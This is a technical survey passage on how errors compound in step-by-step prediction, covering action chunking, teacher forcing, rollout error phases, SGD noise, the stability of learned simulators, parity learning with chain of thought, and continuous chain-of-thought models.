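A rival account of chunking comes from Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They assume a system that preserves errors instead of damping them. A deviation of size $e$ carries over to the next state, and the policy's reaction to it can add up to $e$ more, so $r=2$ and the error can grow as $2^H$. With chunks of $k$ actions, the deviation at the start of a chunk carries over and each of the $k$ actions adds up to $e$, which makes $(k+1)e$ after $k$ steps. The growth over the whole horizon is then

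$$(k+1)^{H/k}.$$

For $k=10$ this is a factor of 1.27 per step, and for $k=20$ it is 1.16. The growth is still exponential for a fixed chunk length, but much slower.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step from an observation $k$ steps old. Chunking therefore protects against compounding because it uses older observations, which contain less accumulated error, and not because it makes fewer decisions. They compared the methods on simulated manipulation tasks, including the 90 tasks of the Libero-90 benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent.

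| Task | New action each step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Fitting a square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay was enough on Libero-90 but not for hanging a tool. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to averaging. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations, and choosing among these observations at random recovers most of the benefit. Part of the gain is unrelated to errors, because human demonstrators pause, for example after gripping a drawer handle, and a policy that receives only the current state cannot determine how long the pause has lasted.

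Goyal (2026) measured whether errors shrink or grow in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. At many states in each task, Goyal disturbed one action by about the policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Over 24 steps, the gap shrank by at least half at no more than 5.5% of states in any task, and at least doubled at 3% to 31% of states, depending on the task. At most states it did neither. On four of the tasks, the typical growth was between 1% and 3% per step, so $r$ was close to 1.

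The gap grew mostly early, at least doubling over the first eight steps at 40% to 85% of states, and then tended to level off. This growth does not contradict the chunking theorem, because the strict definition of stability allows an early rise. But the theorem also requires the gap to shrink afterwards, and it rarely did. The success of chunking in tasks like these is therefore weak evidence that damping is the cause.

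Letting the policy choose a new action at every step seldom helped either. Where an error grew without this feedback, the feedback often slowed the growth but almost never made the error shrink. Goyal's test disturbs only the arm's position commands, one disturbance at a time, so it does not show how errors from successive steps combine. Goyal suggests training policies on disturbed states, because ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of recovery and so do little to determine $r$ away from the expert's path.

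## What training on single steps leaves undetermined

A loss on single steps with correct inputs measures the new error $b$ that each step adds. It gives little information about the multiplying factor $r$, because correct inputs contain no errors to multiply. Two models can therefore have the same training loss but behave very differently in a long rollout. For example, one small model has zero training loss in every case, but its rollout error ranges from zero to exponentially large.

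### Learning gradient descent one step at a time

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, use a chain of thought made of numbers. Each task hides a list of $D$ weights. The model sees $L$ examples, each consisting of $D$ random inputs and one output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. Gradient descent finds the weights by starting from zero and repeatedly adjusting its estimate to fit the examples better:

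$$s_{k+1}=s_k-\frac{\eta}{L}X\left(X^\top s_k-y\right).$$

Here $s_k$ is the estimate after $k$ steps, $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ holds the outputs, and $\eta$ is the step size. The training data contain $K$ such steps for each of $M$ tasks. A small attention model (attention is the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input) reads the examples and the current estimate, then predicts the next estimate. Each step has its own loss and is given a correct input, so this is per-stage supervision with teacher forcing.

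To make the mathematics tractable, the theory fixes most of the model's parameters and leaves one adjustable matrix $A$:

$$\hat s_{k+1}=s_k+\frac1L X\left(X^\top A\,s_k+\eta y\right).$$

The term with $y$ pushes the estimate towards fitting the outputs. The term with $A$ depends on the model's current estimate and should weaken the push as the estimate approaches the answer. If $A=-\eta I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, the model performs gradient descent exactly.

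Two ratios determine what the model learns. The context ratio is $\kappa=L/D$, the number of examples per hidden weight. The training budget is

$$\beta=\frac{M(K-1)}{D}.$$

The paper uses $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ for these ratios. Each task contributes $K-1$ steps to the budget because its first step starts from an estimate of zero, so $A$ has no effect on it. A hundred tasks with two steps each therefore provide the same budget as ten tasks with 11 steps each.

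Counting equations shows how much training is enough to determine $A$, which has $D^2$ unknown entries. The model's error on a training step is $\frac1L XX^\top(A+\eta I)s_k$. If $\kappa>1$, $XX^\top$ is invertible, so a perfect fit imposes $D$ equations per step, and the $M(K-1)$ steps determine $A$ once $\beta>1$. If $\kappa<1$, the examples span only $L$ dimensions, so each step imposes only $L$ equations and the condition becomes $\beta\kappa>1$.

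With a smaller budget, infinitely many matrices fit the training data perfectly. Training includes a vanishingly small penalty on large entries, which selects the smallest of these matrices.

### Four kinds of long rollout

Takanami and Pehlevan then run the trained model on new tasks, feeding it its own outputs for far more than $K$ steps. In the limit where $D$, $L$ and $M$ grow together and the step size is small, they find four phases.

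| Phase | Condition | Squared error in a long rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | $\beta>1$ and $\beta\kappa>1$ | The same as for gradient descent |
| Bounded | $\kappa<1$ and $\beta_+<\beta<1/\kappa$ | Stays bounded |
| Exponential | $\kappa<1$ and $\beta_-<\beta<\beta_+$ | Grows exponentially |
| Quadratic | $\kappa<1$ and $\beta<\beta_-$, or $\kappa>1$ and $\beta<1$ | Grows as the square of the number of steps |

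The boundaries $\beta_-$ and $\beta_+$ depend on $\kappa$, with $\beta_-<\kappa<\beta_+<1$. For $\kappa=0.625$ they are about 0.57 and 0.68.

In the recovery phase, the model continues gradient descent correctly for any number of steps, even if it was trained on no more than two. Training on short chains can therefore be enough for a model to run long ones, provided the training states are varied enough to determine the rule.

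### Where quadratic and exponential growth come from

On a new task, each step of the rollout multiplies the current estimate by the matrix $G=I+\frac1L XX^\top A$ and adds a constant push from the examples. An eigenvector of $G$ is a direction that $G$ only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue $r$ is the factor. Let $z_t$ be the estimate's component in such a direction after $t$ steps, and $\eta c$ the push in that direction. Then

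$$z_{t+1}=r\,z_t+\eta c,\qquad z_0=0,$$

which has the form of the earlier error recursion, with the push in place of the new error.

Under true gradient descent, $r$ is slightly below 1 wherever the examples carry information, and $z_t$ settles at the value that fits them. If $r=1$, every step adds the same amount, so $z_t=\eta ct$ and the squared error grows as $t^2$ (error accumulation). If $r$ is above 1, $z_t=\eta c\,(r^t-1)/(r-1)$ and the error grows exponentially (error amplification). The table shows $z_t$ for $\eta=0.1$ and $c=1$ in a direction where the right answer is 1.

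| Steps | $r=0.9$ (gradient descent) | $r=1$ | $r=1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 12.8 | 1,029 |

After two steps the three estimates are almost the same. After ten, the model with $r=1$ has the best answer, but by step 128 its answer is far off. Researchers call it overthinking when further reasoning makes a good answer worse.

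An eigenvalue of 1 does not make the error grow if the push has no component in its direction. When $\kappa<1$, some directions lie outside the span of the examples' inputs. The estimate starts at zero in those directions and stays at zero, because every update is a combination of the inputs. The error can therefore stay bounded in the second phase, even though $G$ still has eigenvalues equal to 1.

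### Why more training can make rollouts worse

With long contexts ($\kappa>1$), a model below the recovery threshold responds exactly as it should to estimates in the directions that the training states cover, and not at all in the others. In those other directions $r=1$ because the model doesn't respond, so the error grows quadratically rather than exponentially. For $\kappa=2$, half the necessary budget, $\eta=0.15$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the paper's formula gives a squared error of about 78 after 100 steps, compared with 1 for predicting zero for every weight.

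With short contexts, the model passes through a worse stage as training tasks are added. Each training step constrains the model's reaction only in the dimensions that the task's examples cover. When there are few tasks, their states hardly overlap, and the smallest matrix that fits them reacts correctly in a few directions and barely at all elsewhere. As tasks are added, the states overlap more, and the matrix can satisfy every constraint while its reactions are partly wrong in the unconstrained dimensions. A new task's examples differ and expose these errors. In some directions the model then pushes harder as the estimate grows, and $r$ rises above 1. With still more training, the constraints leave less room for wrong reactions, which disappear at recovery.

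The next table applies the formulas to tasks with 96 hidden weights, 60 examples ($\kappa=0.625$) and two training steps. The third column is the squared distance between $A$ and the correct matrix, as a share of its value before training.

| Training tasks | Budget $\beta$ | Distance from the correct rule | Long rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.50 | 58% | Quadratic growth |
| 62 | 0.65 | 48% | Exponential growth |
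| 96 | 1.00 | 27% | Bounded |
| 168 | 1.75 | 0% | Recovery |

The training loss is zero in all four rows. Testing single steps on new tasks would show that the first three models have not learned the rule, but it would rank them in the wrong order for long rollouts. The model trained on 62 tasks is closer to the correct rule than the model trained on 48 and makes smaller one-step errors on average, but its rollouts eventually become far worse.

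### Tests and limits of the theory

Takanami and Pehlevan simulated the one-matrix model with $D=96$, $K=2$ and $\eta=0.15$, averaging eight runs. At $\kappa=2$ the measured excess error over gradient descent followed the predicted curve. At $\kappa=0.625$ the long-run error rose with the budget and then fell, which matches the predicted phases.

They also trained complete attention layers with no parameters fixed. These tasks had 32 hidden weights and 24 examples ($\kappa=0.75$), again with two training steps, and the rollouts lasted 128 steps. One model used linear attention, and the other used two heads of softmax attention, the kind in language models. In both, the error was fairly low at small budgets, grew rapidly during the rollout at intermediate budgets, and dropped abruptly to a stable level at larger ones. The linear model showed a fairly sharp change within the failing range,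 consistent with a switch from accumulation to amplification. The change was gradual for softmax attention, where the matrix that multiplies an error depends on the current estimate, so it varies within a rollout.

The mathematics is more rigorous for long contexts than for short ones. For $\kappa<1$, the derivation replaces the learned matrix with a random one that matches three of its average properties. It also assumes that the decisive eigenvalues change sign only at $\beta_-$ and $\beta_+$. The simulations support both steps but do not prove them.

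The setting also differs greatly from a written chain of thought. The state is a list of numbers, the model sees only the latest state, and nothing is random once the task is set. A language model can reread the question and its earlier steps, and many of its mistakes have no numerical size that could grow. Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that their result may explain why fine-tuning on long chains of thought sometimes lowers a language model's performance before raising it, but they did not test this on a language model. The safest conclusion to carry over is that a perfect fit to every supervised step need not determine what a model does in states that training never covered.

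### Training noise and swings in reward

In that model, the data don't determine the rule. Long rollouts can also vary greatly when data are plentiful and the held-out one-step loss is almost constant. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) found this in behavior cloning. Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time, so each update moves the weights partly at random.

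The main experiment used Walker2d, the simulated walking figure. Block and colleagues made the task as easy as they could. The learner had 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, the expert always acted the same way in the same state, and the learner's network could represent the expert exactly. The one-step loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly during training, but the reward, averaged over 20 rollouts, swung sharply, even between consecutive updates. They then took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with a good reward and moved its weights slightly in two gradient directions. The one-step loss changed smoothly, while the reward jumped up and down.

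Across 278 variations of the training method, neither standard regularization nor changes to the network's size or type stopped the swings. Fresh demonstrations at every update didn't stop them either, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Much larger batches and a rapidly shrinking learning rate did help, but they made training slower or needed more computation. Both reduce the randomness of the updates, so Block and colleagues concluded that the rollout magnifies this randomness, an effect they named gradient variance amplification.

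They also constructed a system in which tiny differences between policies matter this much. Suppose a policy differs from the expert's by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance from the resting state. Its cloning loss over $H$ steps is at most of order $H\delta^2$, but in the worst case it loses reward of order

$$H\left(e^{cH\delta}-1\right)$$

for some constant $c$. With $H=1{,}000$, $\delta=0.005$ and all constants set to 1, the loss is 0.025 and the exponential term is 148. Other policies at the same distance from the expert suffer no such loss. Block and colleagues suggest that training noise keeps moving the weights between policies of the two kinds.

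### Averaging the weights

A cheap remedy is to keep a running average of the weights alongside the weights themselves. After each update the average becomes

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where $\theta_{t+1}$ is the new set of weights and $\gamma$ is a small number. Training continues from $\theta$, but the policy that acts uses $\tilde\theta$. In every control setup that Block and colleagues tried, this average greatly reduced the swings, and it never lowered performance. Its benefit was smaller on some tasks, such as a simulated humanoid, where the swings were milder to begin with.

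They explain the benefit with a model that has a single weight. The one-step loss rises smoothly as the weight moves away from its best value, but the reward collapses once the weight is more than a certain distance away, as when a walker overbalances and falls. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1, the noise in each gradient has variance 1, and the reward collapses beyond a distance of 0.1. The weight then varies around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.23, and is beyond that distance about two-thirds of the time. An average of the weight with $\gamma=0.001$ has a standard deviation of 0.022 and is beyond that distance at fewer than one in 100,000 checkpoints.

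Averaging works here because the noisy weights scatter around a good value. It would not help the gradient-descent model in its exponential phase, where training has converged to a matrix that fits the data perfectly but is still wrong.

Block and colleagues looked for the same effect in language, using 12-layer transformers with 270 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The validation loss barely changed from one training update to the next. But over 23 consecutive updates, the model continued one prompt, about a boy and a dog who find a ball, in four different ways, although it always chose its most probable token. In one continuation, the two fight over the ball until the boy's mother steps in. In another, a frog brings it back from a pit.

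Averaging the weights made training steadier and faster, and produced the model with the best next-token predictions without the usual gradual reduction of the learning rate. The evidence that long outputs became worse is much weaker for language than for control, where a walker that takes a different step may fall over. The researchers had no agreed measure of a good story, so they counted how often neighboring checkpoints disagreed, and a different story is not necessarily worse.

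### Eigenvalues of learned simulators

Simulators allow a more direct check, because researchers can compute how a trained network multiplies small errors. In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, for 29 learned simulators of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos. The Jacobian's largest eigenvalue corresponds to $r$ for small errors. The calculation needs one state and no rollout.

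Two of the simulators predict the next state directly. The other 27 predict the rate of change, which a conventional numerical method uses to advance the state by a short time step, usually 0.001. Some use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, and the others use a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which works on the waves that make up the state. The table compares four simulators, and its fourth column shows how much an error in the worst direction would grow over 100 steps if the eigenvalue stayed the same.

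| Simulator | Largest eigenvalue | Growth rate per unit of time | Error growth over 100 steps | Measured error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state, MLP | 1.0493 | 48.1 | 123-fold | 0.59 |
| Next state, FNO | 1.0620 | 60.2 | 410-fold | 0.034 |
| Rate of change, MLP | 1.00018 | 0.18 | 1.02-fold | 0.0013 |
| Rate of change, FNO | 1.00020 | 0.20 | 1.02-fold | 0.00011 |

In a chaotic system, small differences between two states grow, so an accurate simulator must also magnify small errors and should have an eigenvalue above 1. Ainslie and colleagues estimate the correct eigenvalue for this equation at about 1.00025 per step. The simulators that predict a rate of change come close to this value, while the other two magnify errors hundreds of times faster than the real system does.

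This result follows partly from the design. A simulator that adds a correction to the current state has eigenvalues near 1 whatever the network has learned, as long as the correction is small. An eigenvalue near 1 is therefore not evidence of a good model, although a close match to the system's own growth rate is some evidence.

The simulators also differ in their one-step errors, so comparing them does not hold loss equal. If the FNO that predicts the next state had magnified its errors by 1.062 per step, its total error after ten steps would have been about 13 times its one-step error, compared with ten times if errors had not grown at all. Yet its measured error was about 300 times that of the FNO that predicts the rate of change. Most of the early difference must come from larger one-step errors, or from brief bursts of growth that the largest eigenvalue does not capture. The eigenvalue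 matters more later in the rollout.

For simulators that predict a rate of change, the error after $p$ steps is at first about $p$ times the one-step error. With steps of length 0.001, the derivation assumes far fewer than 1,000 steps. The measurements fitted this linear growth well up to 11 steps, scattered more at 101 and departed from it at 1,001. While the growth is linear, the one-step error matters most. Two FNO simulators with the same eigenvalue to four decimal places differed about fivefold in their error after ten steps, because one had been trained with an extra penalty on errors in the fine detail.

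Ainslie and colleagues also tried to use training to control how errors multiply. Their new loss penalizes each one-step error and also the product of that error and the Jacobian, which estimates the error after the next step. They fitted the growth of the error over the first 100 steps to a power of time, and the exponent fell from between 0.95 and 1.00 to between 0.92 and 0.97 for the three FNO simulators they compared. The largest eigenvalue hardly changed, so the improvement apparently came from steering errors away from the directions in which they grow fastest. Several of the MLP simulators trained this way still became unstable in the longest rollouts because their one-step errors remained large.

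## Experiments that supervise every stage of a chain

Training the gradient-descent model with a loss on every step did not determine how it behaved in unfamiliar states. In other tasks, models learn a chain with this kind of supervision and learn nothing without it. The standard example is parity, where the input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The subset stays the same throughout training, and the learner has to work out which bits belong to it.

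The problem splits into small steps that each multiply two earlier values. With eight hidden bits, a chain can multiply the bits in pairs to get four products, multiply those in pairs to get two, and multiply the last two to get the answer. These products form a binary tree. For $k$ hidden bits, where $k$ is a power of two, the tree has $k-1$ products in $\log_2 k$ levels, so 32 hidden bits need 31 products in five levels.

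### Why final answers teach so little

A guess that gets every hidden bit right except one predicts the answer no better than chance. Suppose the hidden subset is bits 3, 7, 12 and 20, and the learner guesses 3, 7, 12 and 21. The guess gives the right answer only when bits 20 and 21 match, which is half the time. Gradient descent improves a model through small changes that each reduce the loss, but here a partly correct subset does not reduce the loss.

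Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on an earlier theorem. If the possible targets are all uncorrelated with one another, as parities are, the part of the gradient that depends on the correct target has a variance inversely proportional to the number of targets. A 64-bit input has about $1.8\times10^{18}$ subsets of 32 bits, so a tiny amount of noise hides this part. They prove that, with a finite training set, when the number of bits in the parity, $k$, grows in proportion to the input length, a method that sees only slightly inaccurate gradients of the average loss needs a large number of them to do better than always guessing zero.

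The proof lets an adversary choose the inaccuracies, which is harsher than ordinary rounding error. The difficulty also lies in the averaged gradients and not in the data, since Gaussian elimination can find the subset by combining about as many examples as there are bits.

Supervising the intermediate products removes the obstacle. Each product at the bottom of the tree multiplies two of the 64 bits, so there are only 2,016 candidate pairs. The right pair's product matches the supervised value in every example, while any other pair's matches about half the time. With 100,000 examples, chance correlations are around 0.003, so the right pair is easy to identify.

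### Four ways to train the same chain

Kim and Suzuki's model is a one-layer transformer that multiplies pairs of values, each 1 or −1. Its attention takes a weighted average of earlier values, and a fixed function $\phi$ turns the average into the output. If the attention falls equally on the two values to be multiplied, the average is 1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they differ. The function maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, which is the product. Because $\phi$ is fixed, the model only has to learn which positions to attend to.

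Kim and Suzuki trained this model on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 8, 16 or 32 hidden bits, in four ways.

| Loss | Inputs to each step during training | 8 bits | 16 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | The model's own outputs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Every step | The model's own outputs | Solves | Fails | Fails |
| Every step | Correct values (teacher forcing) | Solves | Solves | Solves |
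| Every step | The model's own outputs, with consistency checks | Solves | Solves | Solves |

With a loss on the final answer only, the attention stayed almost uniform and the model predicted roughly zero for every input. A deeper transformer did no better. When training supervised every step and used the model's own outputs, the loss over all steps fell considerably for 32 bits, but the loss on the final answer never fell below that of a constant guess, and training eventually became unstable.

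The own-output model failed even though its errors had fewer steps to propagate through. Its attention could reach only lower levels of the tree, so it needed five passes for 32 bits. The teacher-forced model did not have this restriction.

### How unsolved levels block the ones above

At the start of training, attention spreads evenly over the input. The average of 64 random bits is close to zero, so every bottom product is near −0.94 whatever the bits are. The attention for a second-level product must then select its two inputs from values that carry almost no information, so the loss on that product provides no useful training signal.

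In the 32-bit tree, the final answer can be close to chance (50%) even when most of the bottom level is right. If every higher step is perfect and each of the 16 bottom products is independently right 99% of the time, the final answer is right 86% of the time. This falls to 59% when each product is right 95% of the time, and to 51% at 90%. This is consistent with the 32-bit run, in which the loss over all steps fell while the final answer stayed at chance.

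The higher levels also disturb the lower ones, because when the model trains on its own outputs, the loss on a high product sends gradients back through every level below it. In Kim and Suzuki's analysis, the effect of a weight on later values can grow at each level by a factor of up to the steepest slope of $\phi$. That slope is 4 in their experiments, so the effect could grow 256-fold over the four levels above the lowest. They write that errors in this setting amplify exponentially and drown out the useful gradients. The model still learned the 8-bit problem, which has only three levels.

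The consistency checks stop this interference. In the theoretical version, the model also processes random unlabeled strings. If a product on the previous level is near −1 for all of them, it cannot be informative, and the model sets everything above it to zero. The experiments used a simpler test that checked whether any attention weight exceeded 0.4, because a trained step puts 0.5 on each of its two inputs. With this test, the loss fell in stages as the model solved each level and the next one switched on.

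Both checks detect only whether a step has started to respond to its inputs, not whether its product is right. They help by making the levels learn in order, from the bottom up. Teacher forcing needs no such order, because every step receives correct inputs from the beginning and all levels can learn at once. In the theory, teacher forcing needs a single gradient update, while the checked version needs one for each level.

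### Why the trained chain does not drift

Teacher forcing usually doesn't train a model to handle its own mistakes. The parity model avoids this problem because correct inputs to a product come in only four combinations of signs, and the training data contain all of them. In the gradient-descent task, by contrast, the states seen in training could miss whole directions that a new task would reach.

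The function $\phi$ is also flat at 1, 0 and −1, the three averages that correct inputs can produce. In the experiments, if the average is off by a small amount $u$, the output is off by

$$4u^2.$$

The table shows this error at each level of the tree when every hidden bit is +1, so both inputs to each product are off by the same amount.

| Error in the bottom products | One level up | Two levels up | Three levels up |
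|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

Squaring therefore shrinks errors below 0.25 and magnifies larger ones. Here the factor $r$ from the earlier recursion varies with the size of the error.

Errors never disappear completely, because slightly misplaced attention adds a new error at each step. If this shifts the average by at most $a$, the error $e$ at one level and the error $e'$ at the next satisfy $e'\le4(a+e)^2$. For $a=0.05$, the error stays below 0.02 in a tree of any depth. For $a$ above 1/16, the bound has no fixed point and keeps rising. Kim and Suzuki prove that, for long inputs, the error is likewise small after the single teacher-forced update and stays small along the whole chain.

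If a product has the wrong sign, the next step receives another of the four familiar combinations, applies its function correctly, and gets a wrong value. The flat function, like rounding, repairs small numerical errors but does not correct wrong bits. The function was also built into the design, and training only had to find the right positions, so these experiments give no evidence that per-stage supervision produces stability by itself.

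### Moving the steps into the layers

Writing out every product slows down the answer. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a deeper transformer to compute the products internally and return the answer in one pass. An earlier method, implicit chain of thought, removes the written steps from the training data one at a time. Huang and colleagues' curriculum, Log-ICoT, removes a whole level of the tree at a time, which reduces the number of stages from $k-1$ to $\log_2 k$.

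Their experiment used 30-bit inputs, 16 hidden bits and four layers. The 15 products disappear from the input as follows.

| Stage | Products replaced by zeros | Products in the loss | Layer that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 1 | 4 |

From the second stage on, each new layer trains on the model's own values, because it reads products that the layers below it have computed. It does so only after those values have become accurate. The consistency checks enforced the same order in the one-layer model.

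Huang and colleagues identify two ways that supervising every stage can fail. First, an untrained layer attends evenly to its inputs, so it outputs roughly −1 at every position. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which would carry this constant into all later layers. For an $n$-bit input, the part of the gradient that marks the right pair is of order $1/n^2$, while the stray terms from the constant are of order $1/n$. For 30 bits, the noise is about 30 times larger than the signal, ignoring constant factors. Second, small errors from earlier stages enter every later average and can swamp the gradient of the layer being trained.

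Their analysis uses four safeguards against these problems:

- Gates: each layer writes new values only at the positions of its own level and copies everything else unchanged. This keeps the constant out of later layers.
- A restricted attention mask: a product can attend only to lower levels, as in the one-layer model.
- Integer rounding: after every update, each attention score moves to the nearest integer. Changes of less than one half, which include the noise, vanish, and the two right positions end up with exactly equal scores.
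- Per-stage learning rates: the signal weakens as a layer has more positions to choose from, which number 30, 38, 42 and 44 in the four stages. The learning rate rises with the square of that number, so it is about twice as large in the last stage as in the first. The right scores then reach the same integer every time.

Rounding also protects layers that are already trained. $\phi$ is flat at the correct values, so the gradients for these layers are extremely small, and rounding cancels the change they would cause.

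With these safeguards, Huang and colleagues prove that one update per stage is enough for sufficiently long inputs and large batches. The experiment is far from meeting those conditions. The proof uses at least $n^{2+\varepsilon}$ examples per stage and sets the integer score to $n^{\varepsilon/16}$, rounded up. For 30 bits and $\varepsilon=1$, the score is 2, which would leave about two-thirds of the attention on the wrong positions.

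Huang and colleagues trained the model for 500 updates per stage with a standard optimizer. The loss jumped each time a level was removed but quickly returned to near zero, and the final model got every validation example right. Each layer attended almost entirely to the two correct positions. The listed settings give a single learning rate for all stages and do not mention rounding, so the run may have succeeded without stage-specific learning rates or rounding. The experiment shows that the staged curriculum can work on a small problem, but they report no ablations, so it is unclear which safeguards it needs.

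The gates and the mask both come from the known tree. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's reasoning has no ready-made levels like the tree's, so someone would have to decide where to divide the curriculum.

### Imitating steps, then aiming at the answer

In the parity experiments, each step has a single correct value. Many chains have more than one good route, and a loss that rewards imitation then limits the model to the teacher's. Cai and Cao (2026) overcame this limit in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* by changing the supervision partway through training.

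As in Takanami and Pehlevan's task, the model estimates hidden weights from examples, step by step. In the first stage, the targets are the steps of gradient descent, and the theory uses teacher forcing. In the second stage, the model runs on its own estimates, and the loss at every step is the squared distance between its estimate and the true weights, so it can reach them by any method.

After both stages the model had learned a faster method than its teacher's. The heavy-ball method adds momentum to gradient descent:

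$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t g_t+\beta_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ set how much weight each part gets. The last term repeats a fraction of the previous move. A standard calculation for large problems with twice as many examples as weights shows how much this helps. With the step size of 0.5 that Cai and Cao gave the teacher, the slowest part of the error shrinks by about 4% per step under gradient descent. Under a well-tuned heavy-ball method it eventually shrinks by about 29% per step.

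The model can learn this because it attends to all its earlier estimates, each labeled with its position in the chain. Their theorem shows that in the second half of the chain, the model's estimate at step $t+1$ is close to the best heavy-ball estimate at step $t$. The proof requires the chain to be extremely short compared with the number of weights, so it gives little guidance about the experiments, which used 24-step chains with 12 or 16 weights.

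The experiments do include ablations:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Both stages | Closely matches heavy-ball |
| Both stages, without position labels | Similar to gradient descent |
| First stage only | Similar to gradient descent |
| Second stage only | Breaks down with infinite or undefined gradients |

Lower learning rates only delayed the breakdown in the last case. The breakdown likely happened because an untrained model can amplify its own estimates at every step, and the gradients grow with them. Imitation first gives the model a rule that is stable in a rollout, which training on rollouts can then improve.

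These results are weaker evidence for teacher forcing itself. In the experiments, Cai and Cao dropped it from the first stage and compared the model's own estimates with the teacher's, and they report that strict teacher forcing gives similar results. Correct inputs mattered much more for parity. This may be because a gradient-descent step pulls a poor estimate back towards the answer, while later steps in a parity tree cannot repair a wrong product.

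### Chains of vectors in language models

Each step of a parity problem has one correct value, which anyone who knows the subset can compute. When a language model reasons in vectors instead of words, its steps have no such known values. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, compared two ways around this problem on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

Their own method, C-MTP, takes a written solution and replaces every two, three or four consecutive tokens with the average of their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The model reads these averages and predicts all the tokens of the next group at once. The correct averages are known in advance, so training can supervise every stage and give the model correct inputs throughout, which is called teacher forcing. An earlier method, CODI, produces a fixed number of vectors,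 often six, and runs on its own outputs during training. Its vectors have no individual targets. The loss covers the final answer and how closely the model's internal state just before the answer matches that of a model that wrote its steps out.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. The first three rows are averages over four sets of school mathematics problems, and the last row is for harder competition problems. C-MTP compresses tokens in pairs. CODI uses six vectors in the first two rows and ten in the others.

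| Solutions used in training | Average length in tokens | Written chain | C-MTP | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 21 | 48.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Short sentences | 56 | 43.5 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| Written by a language model | 134 | 37.8 | 31.2 | 26.0 |
| Competition problems, written by a language model | 243 | 23.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |

Neither method is consistently better, and both do much worse than written reasoning on the hardest problems. Adding a target for each vector made little difference. Sim-CoT, a variant of CODI, trains a separate decoder to reconstruct each written step from its vector. On the main school mathematics test, it scored 54.0% against CODI's 53.0% when both were trained on equations, but 44.4% against CODI's 47.8% when both were trained on sentences.

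Yerram and colleagues also measured how much of C-MTP's loss comes from its own mistakes. They supplied part of a correct solution and let the model finish. These are the accuracies for the models trained on sentences:

| Share of the solution supplied | Written chain | C-MTP, groups of two | C-MTP, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 44.6 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 59.7 | 42.1 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 65.9 | 49.1 | 26.5 |
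| 90% | 92.8 | 71.5 | 63.6 |
| All | 99.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

With the whole solution supplied, the model only has to read off the answer, so the last row shows how much averaging the tokens reduces performance. If averaging reduces performance by the same proportion when the model works alone, it explains roughly a quarter of the gap between C-MTP and the written chain in the first row. The rest comes from wrong predictions and their effects on later steps, which this test cannot separate.

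In the table, C-MTP did worse when given 30% of a correct solution than when given none. Yerram and colleagues describe the improvement as smooth and do not explain the dip. The supplied solutions may be worded differently from the training data, which would make even correct steps unfamiliar to the model.

One of their examples shows both kinds of error in a single answer. Emma wants to make 72 videos in a month and has made 18, 21 and 15 in the first three weeks, so 18 remain. The model wrote 72 − 18 − 21 = 45 instead of 33. It then computed 45 − 15 = 30, a correct subtraction from a wrong value. Finally, it made a new mistake by adding 30 to 72, and answered 102. Other errors came from predicting tokens in groups. In "3 × 2 = 6.67", the model had to fill a second slot after the 6 and put ".67" in it, and later steps used the wrong number.

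C-MTP picks actual tokens before averaging them, which removes small numerical errors much as the flat function does in the parity model. A wrong digit still passes through uncorrected, as a wrong sign does in that model. Wrong words do less damage than wrong digits. On a test of common sense, accuracy was 70.7% with groups of two tokens and 71.0% with groups of five, compared with 74.4% for written reasoning.

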